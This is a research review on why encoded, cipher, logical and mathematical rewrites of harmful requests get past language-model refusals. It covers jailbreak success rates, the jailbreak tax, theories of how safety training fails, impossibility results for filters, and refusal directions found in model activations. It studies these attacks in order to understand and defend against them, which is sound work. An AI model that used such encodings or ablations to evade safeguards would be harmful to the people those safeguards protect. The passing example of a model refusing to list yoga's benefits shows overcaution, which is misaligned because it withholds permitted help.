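An encoding can only elicit harmful help if the model understands the request. The success rate is therefore roughly a product:

P(harmful help) = P(decodes) × P(harmful help | decodes)

Suppose a model decodes 10% of harmful requests written in a cipher and gives harmful help on 80% of those, so the attack succeeds 8% of the time. If the model's successor decodes 90% and gives harmful help on only 30% of those, the attack succeeds 27% of the time. The attack works more often on the successor, even though the successor refuses a larger share of the requests it decodes.

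The results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 look like a case of this. With ASCII, GPT-4's unsafe rate was nearly twice GPT-3.5's, which led Yuan and colleagues to describe more powerful models as less safe in cipher. But only 48% of GPT-3.5's responses were readable, compared with 100% of GPT-4's. Dividing the unsafe rate by the readable rate gives about 78% for GPT-3.5 (37.2/48) and 68% for GPT-4 (68.3/100). Each readable rate is based on only 50 responses, so that difference means little, but there is no sign that GPT-4's readable responses were more likely to be unsafe. Its overall unsafe rate was higher because it could use the cipher more reliably.

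Some small open models still can't read simple encodings. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested Base64 and ROT13, which shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, on Llama-3.1-8B and on Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. None of the models could decode ROT13, and Llama couldn't decode Base64 either, so the results leave out those combinations. The two Qwen models could read Base64, but it had a limited effect, with average scores of 0.14 and 0.11 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1.

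Models have quickly become able to read more kinds of text. In 2023, GPT-4 could not use a randomly invented alphabet even after more than ten examples. A year later, *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024) described an encoding with adjustable difficulty that worked better on more capable models. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) saw older and smaller models produce gibberish in cipher where some newer ones complied. These tests used only five samples per model, with reasoning switched off.

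Bisconti and colleagues suggest something similar for verse, because smaller models may fail to work out what a metaphor refers to. The GPT-5 family fits this explanation, with success rates of 1.5% for the nano version, 3.7% for mini and 6.1% for the full model, but other families don't. GPT-OSS-20B was much less safe than GPT-OSS-120B (23.3% against 8.9%), Qwen3-32B was less safe than the larger Qwen3-Max, and the three Gemini models were within two points of one another. Size explains at most a small part of the results for verse, since even small models can usually read it.

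Developers can offset a model's greater ability to read these forms by making it less likely to comply with the harmful requests it reads. Claude 2 gave readable responses to 96% of ASCII requests in 2023, and Yuan and colleagues found none of its responses unsafe. GPT-5 is far more capable than GPT-4o mini and better at resisting harmful requests written in set theory. The risk is greatest when a model has just learned to read a form and its refusal training doesn't yet cover it.

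### The jailbreak tax

A model that can read a request in an awkward encoding may still answer it poorly. The jailbreak tax is the drop in a model's accuracy when it answers through a jailbreak. A large jailbreak tax would offer some protection, since an attacker who got past the refusals would receive worse help.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured the tax at Anthropic on five Claude models. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which were ciphers, to harmless multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best, as a determined attacker would, and they did the same for the plain questions. The relative loss is

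tax = 1 − (accuracy through the jailbreak) / (accuracy on the plain question)

Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average (20.4 percentage points). Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, the strongest, lost 7.7% (7.1 percentage points).

The table breaks these averages down by benchmark. The second column shows how many points the models gained on plain questions by reasoning before they answered, which Zhu and colleagues use to measure how much reasoning each benchmark requires. The remaining columns give accuracy without a jailbreak, accuracy with one, and the relative loss.

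| Benchmark | Gain from reasoning | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (biology knowledge) | 1.1 | 82.2 → 55.1 (33%) | 89.9 → 87.8 (2%) |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 6.8 | 53.7 → 37.5 (30%) | 66.7 → 66.7 (0%) |
| VCT (virology) | 7.5 | 47.9 → 32.7 (32%) | 71.9 → 67.4 (6%) |
| CloningScenarios (molecular cloning) | 17.2 | 57.6 → 39.7 (31%) | 97.0 → 73.2 (25%) |
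| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 24.7 | 64.6 → 39.1 (39%) | 92.4 → 87.3 (6%) |

Most of the strongest model's tax comes from a single benchmark. Without CloningScenarios, its average loss would be about 3.5%.

Haiku lost about a third of its accuracy everywhere, probably because it often failed to decode the question and so never reasoned about it. In a check of GPQA transcripts from three of the models, successful decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (r = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku could not. Simple encodings such as Leetspeak, Base64 and Morse code barely reduced the stronger models' accuracy.

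Once a model can decode the question, its performance tends to drop more on tasks that need reasoning. The average loss across all the models was 21.8% on GPQA and 12.0% on WMDP. A model can recall a fact from a slightly garbled question, but a calculation or a chain of deductions needs every detail, and one early mistake spoils the later steps. Zhu and colleagues suggest that decoding also competes with reasoning for the same limited capacity. They didn't test either mechanism directly. Extended thinking does seem to help, since Opus 4.6 lost about 17% on GPQA without it and 6% with it.

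Length is another possible explanation, because jailbreaks that added more tokens caused larger losses (a rank correlation of 0.69). Jailbreaks whose text was harder for a language model to predict did not. CloningScenarios has very long questions, and the typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to them, several times as many as on any other benchmark. The strongest model's one large loss could therefore be due as much to the amount of text it had to decode as to the difficulty of the reasoning. Five benchmarks are too few to separate the two explanations.

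Jailbreaks may also reduce performance more on long tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 trained without refusals worked on open-ended biology research as an agent with tools, and nine of the jailbreaks cut its score by 40% on average.

Each of the 28 jailbreaks applies a fixed template, with an encoding rule for the ciphers, so any model that can decode the prompt recovers the original question unchanged. They don't test mathematical reformulation, because none restates the question as a proof or a problem in set theory. The questions were also harmless, so the results measure accuracy rather than refusal.

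A reformulated request could carry a much higher tax, because the helper model may change what is being asked. In a 2025 study cited by Zhu and colleagues, Nikolić and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 models and Claude 3.5 Haiku on mathematics and biology questions. They found a tax near zero for some jailbreaks but above 90% for those in which a language model rephrased the request. MathPrompt also uses a language model to rewrite requests, and its published success rates don't measure how accurate the harmful answers are.

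## Theoretical arguments about why safety training might not carry over

Some theories suggest that symbolic prompts work because refusal training may cover fewer forms of writing than pre-training does, or because other things the model has learned to do may override it. Others concern safety filters and use proofs from computer science to show that no filter can catch every harmful text. These proofs are sound under their assumptions, but they have almost no bearing on why a model itself fails to refuse. The explanations for that failure are only hypotheses, and the published success rates are consistent with several of them.

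### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed the two hypotheses that most later work uses. Mismatched generalization occurs when an input lies outside the distribution of a model's safety training but within the scope of its pre-training. The model can follow the request, but it has not been trained to refuse requests in that form. Competing objectives arise when a prompt makes the model's training to continue text and follow instructions conflict with its training to be safe. The model may have learned to refuse such requests, but something else in the prompt outweighs that training.

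They used both ideas to design jailbreaks, then tested about 30 methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The main test used 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety evaluations. The researchers labelled every response by hand as harmful, a refusal or unclear. Unclear responses included misunderstandings and answers to the wrong question.

### Mismatched generalization as a set

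Sets make the first hypothesis more precise. Let H be the harmful inputs, U the inputs that a given model can interpret well enough to answer, and R the inputs on which safety training changed the model's behaviour from answering to refusing. The hypothesis is about the inputs in

(H ∩ U) \ R

which means everything in both H and U but not in R.

Suppose a developer trains a model not to reveal how a certain novel ends, using only English requests as examples. The model will probably refuse a new English request for the ending. It may understand the same request in Base64 but fail to refuse it, and so give the ending away. If the request is in a cipher that the model can't read, the model keeps the ending secret only because it doesn't understand the request.

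Refusal training generalizes beyond D, the set of examples the developer trained on, so R is much larger than D and can include forms of writing that D lacks. The hypothesis is that pre-training generalizes further, so that U includes inputs outside R.

In practice R has no sharp edge. A better measure is the change in the probability of refusal,

Δ(x) = P(refuse x after safety training) − P(refuse x before safety training)

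which is large for plain harmful requests and, according to the hypothesis, small for the same requests in an unfamiliar form. Measuring it requires a copy of the model from before its safety training, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

Peláez-González and colleagues base a similar diagram on the training data rather than the model's behaviour. They add a third weakness, lack of robustness, for regions that the safety data covers too thinly. This matters for symbolic prompts because a developer may have included a few harmful formulas in the training data, making coverage thin rather than absent.

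As a model learns to read more forms of input, the gap between the forms it understands (U) and the forms in which it refuses harmful requests (R) widens unless R grows as fast as U. Wei and colleagues saw this with Base64. The table gives percentages of the 32 requests.

| What was in Base64 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmful | GPT-3.5 Turbo, unclear | GPT-4, harmful | GPT-4, unclear | Claude v1.3, harmful |
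|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The request | 0 | 47 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| The answer | 0 | 91 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 3 | 91 | 34 | 0 | 38 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to interpret the fully encoded version, while GPT-4 interpreted it and gave harmful help about a third of the time. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data won't by themselves make safety training keep up with abilities, because safety training may not generalize as broadly. GPT-5's better resistance to harmful requests written in set theory is consistent with this conclusion, since OpenAI also changed its safety training.

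The same table is weaker evidence for mismatched generalization than its fame suggests. When only the request was in Base64, GPT-4 gave harmful help on three requests, up from one in plain text, and Claude v1.3 gave it on none. Another Base64 variant got harmful help from GPT-4 on five requests (16%). With so few requests, these differences could be due to chance. The effect was large only when the answer was in Base64 too, so Wei and colleagues' best-known example of an unfamiliar input depended heavily on the output also being unfamiliar. They explain that the text a model has already written influences whether it goes on to refuse.

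### Average users and attackers

A gap in R may hardly matter for ordinary users, who rarely send harmful requests in strange forms, but it matters much more when someone is looking for it. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, use "safety" to refer to unintended harm and "security" to refer to deliberate attack. They describe mismatched generalization as a case where a loss of safety becomes a security problem.

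A developer can make refusals reliable for most forms of a request x, but an attacker needs only one encoding g for which the model understands g(x) and safety training does not cover it. Most of Wei and colleagues' methods failed on most requests, but at least one method worked for each of the 32 requests on both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. On 317 further requests, at least one of their three best methods worked for 96% on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

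Closing the gap one region at a time also has limits. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and role-play jailbreaks almost never worked on it. But Claude also refused a harmless control request in the same format, and other jailbreak methods still succeeded. The training seems to have added the role-play format to R regardless of content and left the rest of the gap open.

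*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the hypothesis to combinations of techniques. It argues that a model may resist several techniques separately but fail when they are combined, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training. Wei and colleagues' most successful single method was also a combination, with a 94% success rate on GPT-4. However, it combined techniques based on both hypotheses, so its success doesn't show which hypothesis explains the result.

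### Competing objectives and problems to solve

The second hypothesis starts from what training rewards. The reinforcement learning described earlier maximizes something like

J = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the grader's score for response y to request x, and E is the average over requests and responses. π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, KL measures how far apart their response probabilities are, and β sets the size of the penalty. OpenAI's InstructGPT objective also included a term for predicting pre-training text. Wei and colleagues point out that the objective therefore trades safety off against these other terms, and that a larger model or dataset wouldn't remove the trade-off.

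Their controls support the idea that a prompt can exploit this trade-off. One jailbreak set rules for how GPT-4 should phrase its reply, and the model gave harmful help on 25% of requests. When the researchers reversed the rules, the rate fell to zero. The requests were in plain English both times, so unfamiliar notation can't explain the difference.

A harmful request written as a mathematical problem, such as a proof exercise, may create a similar conflict because it resembles both the requests that models are trained to refuse and the problems they are trained to solve. Training includes a very large number of problems for which the right response is a complete solution. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may strengthen the habit of solving them, because a refusal receives no reward.

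A toy model shows why success rates can't separate this from mismatched generalization. Let s be the strength of the push toward refusing and h the strength of the push toward answering, and suppose that

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^(h − s))

For a plain request with s = 4 and h = 1, the model refuses about 95% of the time. If unfamiliar notation weakens the push toward refusing, so that s falls to 1, the refusal rate drops to 50%. If the notation leaves s at 4 but the problem format raises h to 4, the rate also drops to 50%. An experimenter who measures only refusals can't tell these two cases apart, and a real mathematical prompt may well have both effects.

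LogiBreak provides some evidence that a model's tendency to solve the problems it is given is not the whole explanation. Its formulas don't set up a proof or ask for a solution to an equation, yet they succeeded against most models, and the academic framing around them added little. The tendency may have a stronger effect in MathPrompt and the later reformulations, which do pose problems. One test would be to train two copies of a model on the same safety data but different amounts of mathematics, and see whether the copy with more mathematics answers more harmful proof exercises.

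### Are logical prompts really outside the training data?

LogiBreak rests on a specific version of mismatched generalization. Peng and colleagues suppose that refusals depend on patterns of tokens rather than meaning, so a translation that keeps the meaning and changes the tokens should escape them. They write the assumption as

X_logic ∩ D_aligned ≈ ∅

where X_logic is the set of harmful requests translated into logic, D_aligned is the data used for safety training, and ∅ is the empty set. They call this a reasonable working assumption and base it on a survey of earlier alignment datasets, which focus on natural language.

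The assumption that safety training contains few harmful requests written as formulas is plausible, since few people would think of writing one that way before somebody showed that it worked. But nobody has measured this for the closed models in the study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, because OpenAI doesn't publish its safety data. Publishing a model's weights doesn't settle the question either, since weights don't include the training examples. The assumption also becomes less plausible over time, as developers learn of such jailbreaks and can train against them.

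Peng and colleagues also plotted numerical representations of requests in plain language and in formal logic, and the two kinds formed separate clusters. This confirms that formulas differ from sentences, but it doesn't show that formulas lie outside the safety training data, because the plot didn't include that data.

Even if the assumption is true and formulas are missing from D, a model won't necessarily comply, because compliance requires that they be missing from R. In tests by Atil and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 gave unsafe answers to only 6% of LogiBreak's English prompts. Anthropic may have trained it on formulas, or its refusals may have generalized to them from ordinary sentences, in which case LogiBreak could fail even if the assumption is correct for Claude.

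Researchers could test the assumption on a model with public safety data, such as Olmo. They could count the safety examples that contain logical notation, measure how often the model refuses harmful formulas, then add more examples with notation and train it again. A lack of such examples would be a good explanation if adding a modest number made the model refuse new harmful formulas without also making it refuse harmless ones.

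### What the rival explanations predict

Any request that the model understood and answered lies outside R, so the set difference alone doesn't explain why the model answered. At least five causes are possible, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What researchers should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| The safety data doesn't cover the notation | Training on harmful and harmless examples in that notation restores refusals of the harmful ones |
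| The model fails to understand the request | Responses that aren't refusals are mostly irrelevant, and the model can't restate the request in plain language |
| The model recovers the meaning but doesn't act on it | The model can restate the request, and may even identify it as harmful, but still answers it |
| The mathematical task pulls the model toward answering | A problem in ordinary English also succeeds, and a formula without a problem succeeds less often |
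| The filter is weaker than the model | Plain requests fail mainly because a filter blocks them, and the gap shrinks when researchers test the model alone |

Failure to understand symbolic prompts can explain why models rarely refuse them, but not why models give harmful help, because a model that misreads a request can't reliably fulfill it. This explanation therefore fits the irrelevant answers of small models in Chinese better than GPT-4o's detailed answers in English. Weak filters can't be the main explanation either, because symbolic prompts also work on open models such as Llama 3 8B, which refuse plain requests without any filter.

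The other three explanations are compatible with one another. Missing coverage concerns training, while "recovered but not acted on" describes what happens inside the model when it reads a prompt. A model could recover the meaning of a formula but fail to refuse because its training never connected that kind of input to a refusal. The pull toward completing the task could then make a refusal even less likely. Comprehension tests and measurements of internal activations can check whether the model recovers the meaning, but they can't by themselves show which training examples were missing.

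### Why judging meaning is hard

If refusals depend too much on form, an obvious remedy is a filter that judges what a text means. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that such a filter can't work reliably. They describe a filter as a function

f(x) = x if x is in P, and x′ otherwise

where P is the set of permitted texts and x′ is a permitted replacement, such as a refusal. A syntactic filter defines P by visible patterns, such as a list of banned words. A semantic filter defines it by meaning.

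Glukhov and colleagues' first argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Users can send programs to a model, and models can write them, so no semantic filter can always tell whether a program does something forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies to idealized machines with unlimited memory, but add that judging a program's behaviour is hard in practice too, as the long struggle to detect computer viruses shows.

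Their second argument does apply to texts of limited length. If a text is forbidden because of its meaning, a reversibly transformed copy should also be forbidden whenever the recipient can undo the transformation, because the recipient ends up with the same content.

Suppose there are only four possible texts, with A and B permitted and C and D forbidden, and a transformation swaps A with C and B with D. When the model outputs A, a filter can't determine whether the intended message is A or C. If the recipient may know the transformation, the filter has to forbid A, and B for the same reason. Nothing is then permitted, which contradicts the assumption that A and B are. By the general theorem, a semantic filter under these conditions must either permit everything or forbid everything.

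The theorem applies only if the model can carry out any such transformation on its output and the recipient may have a code that the filter lacks. Its standard is also very strict, since one conceivable code is enough to make any text suspect. A real filter only needs to estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. Usually the model also has to learn the code from the conversation, so a filter that checks the prompt and the answer together has more information. Glukhov and colleagues concede that their strict result doesn't cover filters of that kind, and they didn't consider methods that examine a model's internal activations. They have no such theorem for input filters and rely there on the argument from Rice's theorem.

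The argument also fits ciphers better than reformulations written by a helper model. A cipher can be reversed exactly, but a reformulation may lose part of the request, so nobody can be sure of recovering the original. The answers to mathematical prompts are also often readable, so an output filter as capable as the classifier that judged MathPrompt's answers could have caught many of the harmful ones, whatever the form of the prompt.

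### Filters much faster than the model

Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Similarly, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that even a well-designed filter can't guarantee safety if it runs much faster than the model.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers introduced in 1996 as a way to send a message into the future. The sender can make the puzzle quickly, but the solver has to carry out a long series of steps, each depending on the one before, so extra processors don't help. In the standard version the solver has to compute

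r^(2^t) mod n

which means squaring r a total of t times and keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. The number n is the product of two secret primes, and the sender can use them to take a shortcut.

The shortcut is easy to see with small numbers, such as n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver's ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The sender knows that 77 = 7 × 11, so can subtract multiples of (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60 from the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024. That leaves 4, and 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a very large t.

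In the proof, such a puzzle hides a harmful instruction inside a prompt that looks ordinary. A model with enough time can solve the puzzle and recover the instruction, but a filter without that time can't detect the puzzle.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles of this kind are secure. This is a standard conjecture, but no one has proved it, and a large quantum computer would break the version above.
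- Harmless prompts are varied, and the filter has to let most of them through.
- The filter is much faster than the model. If the model can run for about t steps, the filter's running time must grow more slowly than t^ε, for some fixed ε less than 1.
- The filter can't look inside the model when it judges a prompt.

Under these assumptions, for any varied source of harmless prompts there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts that the filter can't tell from the harmless ones. More exactly,

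|P(filter rejects a harmful prompt) − P(filter rejects a harmless prompt)| ≤ δ

where δ shrinks as the puzzle's security increases. If a filter rejects 1% of harmless prompts, it can reject at most 1% plus δ of these harmful ones. On harmless prompts, the constructed model almost always behaves just like the original.

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as one that should hold for any filter-based system, including future ones. That is true in the sense that no fast filter can be safe for every possible model. But the theorem shows only that one can build a model with such a hole, not that every model has one. The model in the proof contains a special routine for finding and solving hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues admit that this may look contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses sometimes turn out to be real.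 They cite a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that seemed to be a theoretical edge case until thieves used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

*Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that the unmodified models on four commercial chat platforms could act on harmful requests that lightweight input filters lacked the computing resources to decode.

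### What the theorem leaves open

Most importantly for symbolic prompts, the theorem doesn't establish whether a model will refuse. It shows that the constructed model responds to the disguised prompt almost exactly as the original model responds to the plain harmful request, so if the original refuses, the constructed one does too. The proof therefore assumes a model that is already willing to help and addresses whether a filter can protect it. MathPrompt and LogiBreak start from models that refuse nearly every plain request, and the theorem doesn't explain why those refusals disappear.

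The theorem also doesn't rule out filters that use about as much computation as the model or that can examine its activations. It doesn't cover a filter that is only ten or a hundred times faster than the model either, because a running time below t^ε implies a much larger difference as t grows. With ε = ½, for example, if the model takes a trillion steps, the filter is limited to about a million. The theorem doesn't specify ε, so it gives no minimum size for a real filter.

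A revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), concludes that filtering requires access to the model's internals and computing resources comparable to the model's own. This goes further than the theorem, which proves that a much faster filter can't give a guarantee for every model but doesn't establish how much computation is needed to stop most attacks on a particular model.

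Set-theory problems and logical formulas are also very different from time-lock puzzles. They contain readable English labels, and nothing suggests that reading them takes more computation than a filter has available. A filter that misses them may simply lack the right training. The same may be true in the revised paper's experiment, where Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of 1,097 jailbreak prompts in plain text and 88% when they were in a Caesar cipher. A program can undo a Caesar cipher in a fraction of a second, so the increase probably reflects what the filter had learned more than how much computing time it had.

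### What the results on output filters mean

Ball and colleagues also prove a separate theorem about output filters. For any sufficiently varied model, one can construct a second model and a measure of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful by that measure, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the original model's. This theorem is stronger in one respect, because it holds even for filters that use more computation than the model, as long as they can't break the puzzle.

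The measure of harm makes this possible. It represents the eventual consequences of an output in the world. Neither the model nor the filter can consult it, and evaluating it can take far longer than the time the filter has. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client, which a reader might not notice until the plan was in use.

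They also state that output filters are trivial to build when it is easy to tell whether an output is harmful. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a model that answers a disguised request with dangerous instructions in plain English, which a competent reader can see are harmful. It is more relevant to answers that are themselves in code or whose harm depends on distant consequences. A practical output filter can still make mistakes on readable text, but neither theorem implies that it must.

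## Measurements of what models understand and how refusal is triggered

A success rate can't show whether a model understood a symbolic prompt or how close it came to refusing. Researchers can test understanding separately, and with an open model they can also measure activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Studies using these methods suggest that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it, and that small models often fail to use a meaning they can identify when asked. But nobody seems to have published activation measurements for harmful requests rewritten as set theory or logic problems, so any account of how models process those prompts relies on analogy.

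### MathPrompt's embedding comparison

An embedding represents a text as a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Bethany and colleagues computed embeddings of their original questions and of the mathematical versions, and compared each pair by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the products, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The result is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The average for MathPrompt was 0.27, which corresponds to an angle of about 74 degrees. Bethany and colleagues inferred that the encoding fundamentally changes how the target model represents a request, and that this change lets the request get past the safety mechanisms.

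The measurement can't support that inference, because the embeddings came from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a separate encoder, and not from a target model. The encoder has about 22 million parameters, while the one open model in the study has 70 billion. A large chat model may understand a problem that such a small encoder can't connect with the original question. MathPrompt's success suggests that the target models usually did understand, since HarmBench's classifier counted an answer only if it addressed the original question.

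Bethany and colleagues also report no baseline for harmless questions. A mathematical problem differs from a short question in length, vocabulary and genre, so harmless questions rewritten as mathematical problems would probably move just as far from their originals. They don't report whether the problems furthest from their originals succeeded most often either, which we would expect if their explanation were correct.

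### The refusal direction

A better measurement uses the target model's own activations. A chat model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a vector for every token. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in these vectors that controls refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one mean from the other:

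r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

They did this for every layer and each formatting token after the user's message. They then chose the candidate vector that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

A difference in means could be a by-product of refusal rather than part of its cause, so they tested it by removal. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, removing it changes an activation x to

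x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

For example, if r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 5), then x · r̂ is 7 and x′ is (0.8, −0.6). The new vector has no component along r̂, and the component perpendicular to r̂ is unchanged.

Across 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests. On HarmBench, removing it permanently raised the attack success rate on Qwen 7B from 7.0% to 79.2%. On Llama 2 7B, the rate reached 79.9% without the model's default system prompt but only 22.6% with it, so removal didn't always disable refusal. Adding the direction increased refusals. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removal hardly affected general ability. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 points.

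Arditi and colleagues also used the refusal direction to study a jailbreak that adds a meaningless-looking string to the end of a request. They tested one such string on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. Harmful requests normally produced activations that pointed strongly along the refusal direction, and they still did when followed by a random string of the same length. With the jailbreak string, the activations resembled those for harmless requests, and the parts of the model that contribute most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the string. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) likewise found that jailbreak prompts reduced the similarity between a model's activations and its refusal direction.

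Later work identified more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including safety refusals and cases where the model lacked an ability. The directions differed, but pushing activations along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. According to a summary in *Minionese*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can control refusal. A low reading on one direction is therefore evidence that a prompt didn't trigger refusal in the usual way, but the prompt may still have triggered it in another way.

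### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Arditi and colleagues left open whether their direction represents refusal itself or a concept such as harm or danger. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting tokens that follow the instruction. Activations at the end of the instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt clustered by whether the model went on to refuse.

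*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* then computed a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the instruction and tested whether its effect differed from that of the refusal direction. After each harmless instruction, the researchers asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm, with "No" or "Certainly" as the possible answers. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed "No" to "Certainly", which a push toward refusal couldn't easily explain. Pushing along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No", so the researchers conclude that this direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm. This second result is weaker evidence, because a direction that promotes the words of refusal might favour "No" whatever the model's judgement.

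*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that for some jailbreaks, the refusal signal was weak although the activations still marked the request as harmful. It also found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on the harmfulness signal. But *HARC* (2026) found that jailbreaks suppress both signals before the model starts to write.

Whether recognizing harm helps trigger refusal may depend on the model. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks each activation down into a few "features" from a large dictionary, many of which match a recognizable concept. The researchers searched for features that influence refusal in seven categories of harm. They called the features common to all seven categories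 "refusal features" and the more specific ones "harm features". Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for much larger sets of random features. Recognizing a kind of harm seems to help trigger refusal in these models.

Yeo and colleagues then had GPT-4o restore explicit wording to harmful requests that had been reworded to look harmless. For requests that the models refused when explicit, the table shows how much weaker the features were in the disguised version than in the explicit one.

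| Model and result of the disguise | Refusal features | Harm features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, jailbreak succeeded | 73% weaker | 49% weaker |
| Gemma-2-2B, jailbreak failed | 18% weaker | 30% weaker |
| Llama-3.1-8B, jailbreak succeeded | 40% weaker | 10% weaker |
| Llama-3.1-8B, jailbreak failed | 10% weaker | 5% weaker |

In Llama, a successful disguise weakened refusal but left the harm features mostly intact, as Zhao and colleagues found for some jailbreaks. In Gemma, it weakened both refusal and the harm features. These disguises are probably the closest published comparison for mathematical reformulation, because they also rewrite the request and leave it readable.

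*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested linear probes, simple classifiers that detect harmful requests from a model's activations. The probes clearly beat keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat it, but much of the advantage disappeared on an independent set, where they also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Such probes evidently respond partly to alarming words, which is a serious weakness when measuring rewritten prompts. If a mathematical version of a request scored low, the model might have missed the harm, or the helper model might have removed the words that the probe relies on.

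### A cipher that hides the signal from the gate

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) traces how a model gets from detecting sensitive content to refusing. In a companion study of four models, a probe could detect politically sensitive prompts with 94% to 99% accuracy, but the models' typical responses ranged from propaganda to accurate answers, so detection alone evidently doesn't determine the response.

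The main study, first posted in April 2026 and since revised, examines Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, using 120 pairs of prompts for each. Qwen's pairs covered political topics; one, for example, matched a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 with a question about the Berlin Wall that year. The pairs for Phi and Gemma matched harmful requests with harmless ones of similar structure.

In Qwen, a detection signal forms at layers 15 and 16 of 36. At layer 17, an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, passes this signal on. Frank calls this head the gate because later heads depend on it to strengthen the push toward refusal. Phi and Gemma each have a similar head at layer 13. Frank found the gates by swapping the activations of individual heads between the two prompts of a pair and measuring the change in the probability of the answer to the control prompt.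 Switching off the gate weakened five of the six later heads tested in Qwen, three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma.

The gate alone has little effect on the final behaviour. With Phi's gate switched off, human raters still counted 32 of 33 responses as refusals, compared with 33 of 33 normally. Switching off ten heads across several layers cut the count to 8 of 33.

Frank then rewrote the prompts in a letter-substitution cipher, which the models had to learn from examples in the prompt. The table gives the strongest detection signal at any layer, in arbitrary units that aren't comparable between models. It also gives the drop in the signal's response to swapping the gate's activation.

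| Model | Prompts | Signal, plain text | Signal, cipher | Drop in the gate's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Political | 142.3 | 48.5 | 70% |
| Phi-4-mini | Harmful requests | 37.1 | 4.3 | about 99% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Harmful requests | 97.6 | 28.9 | about 99% |

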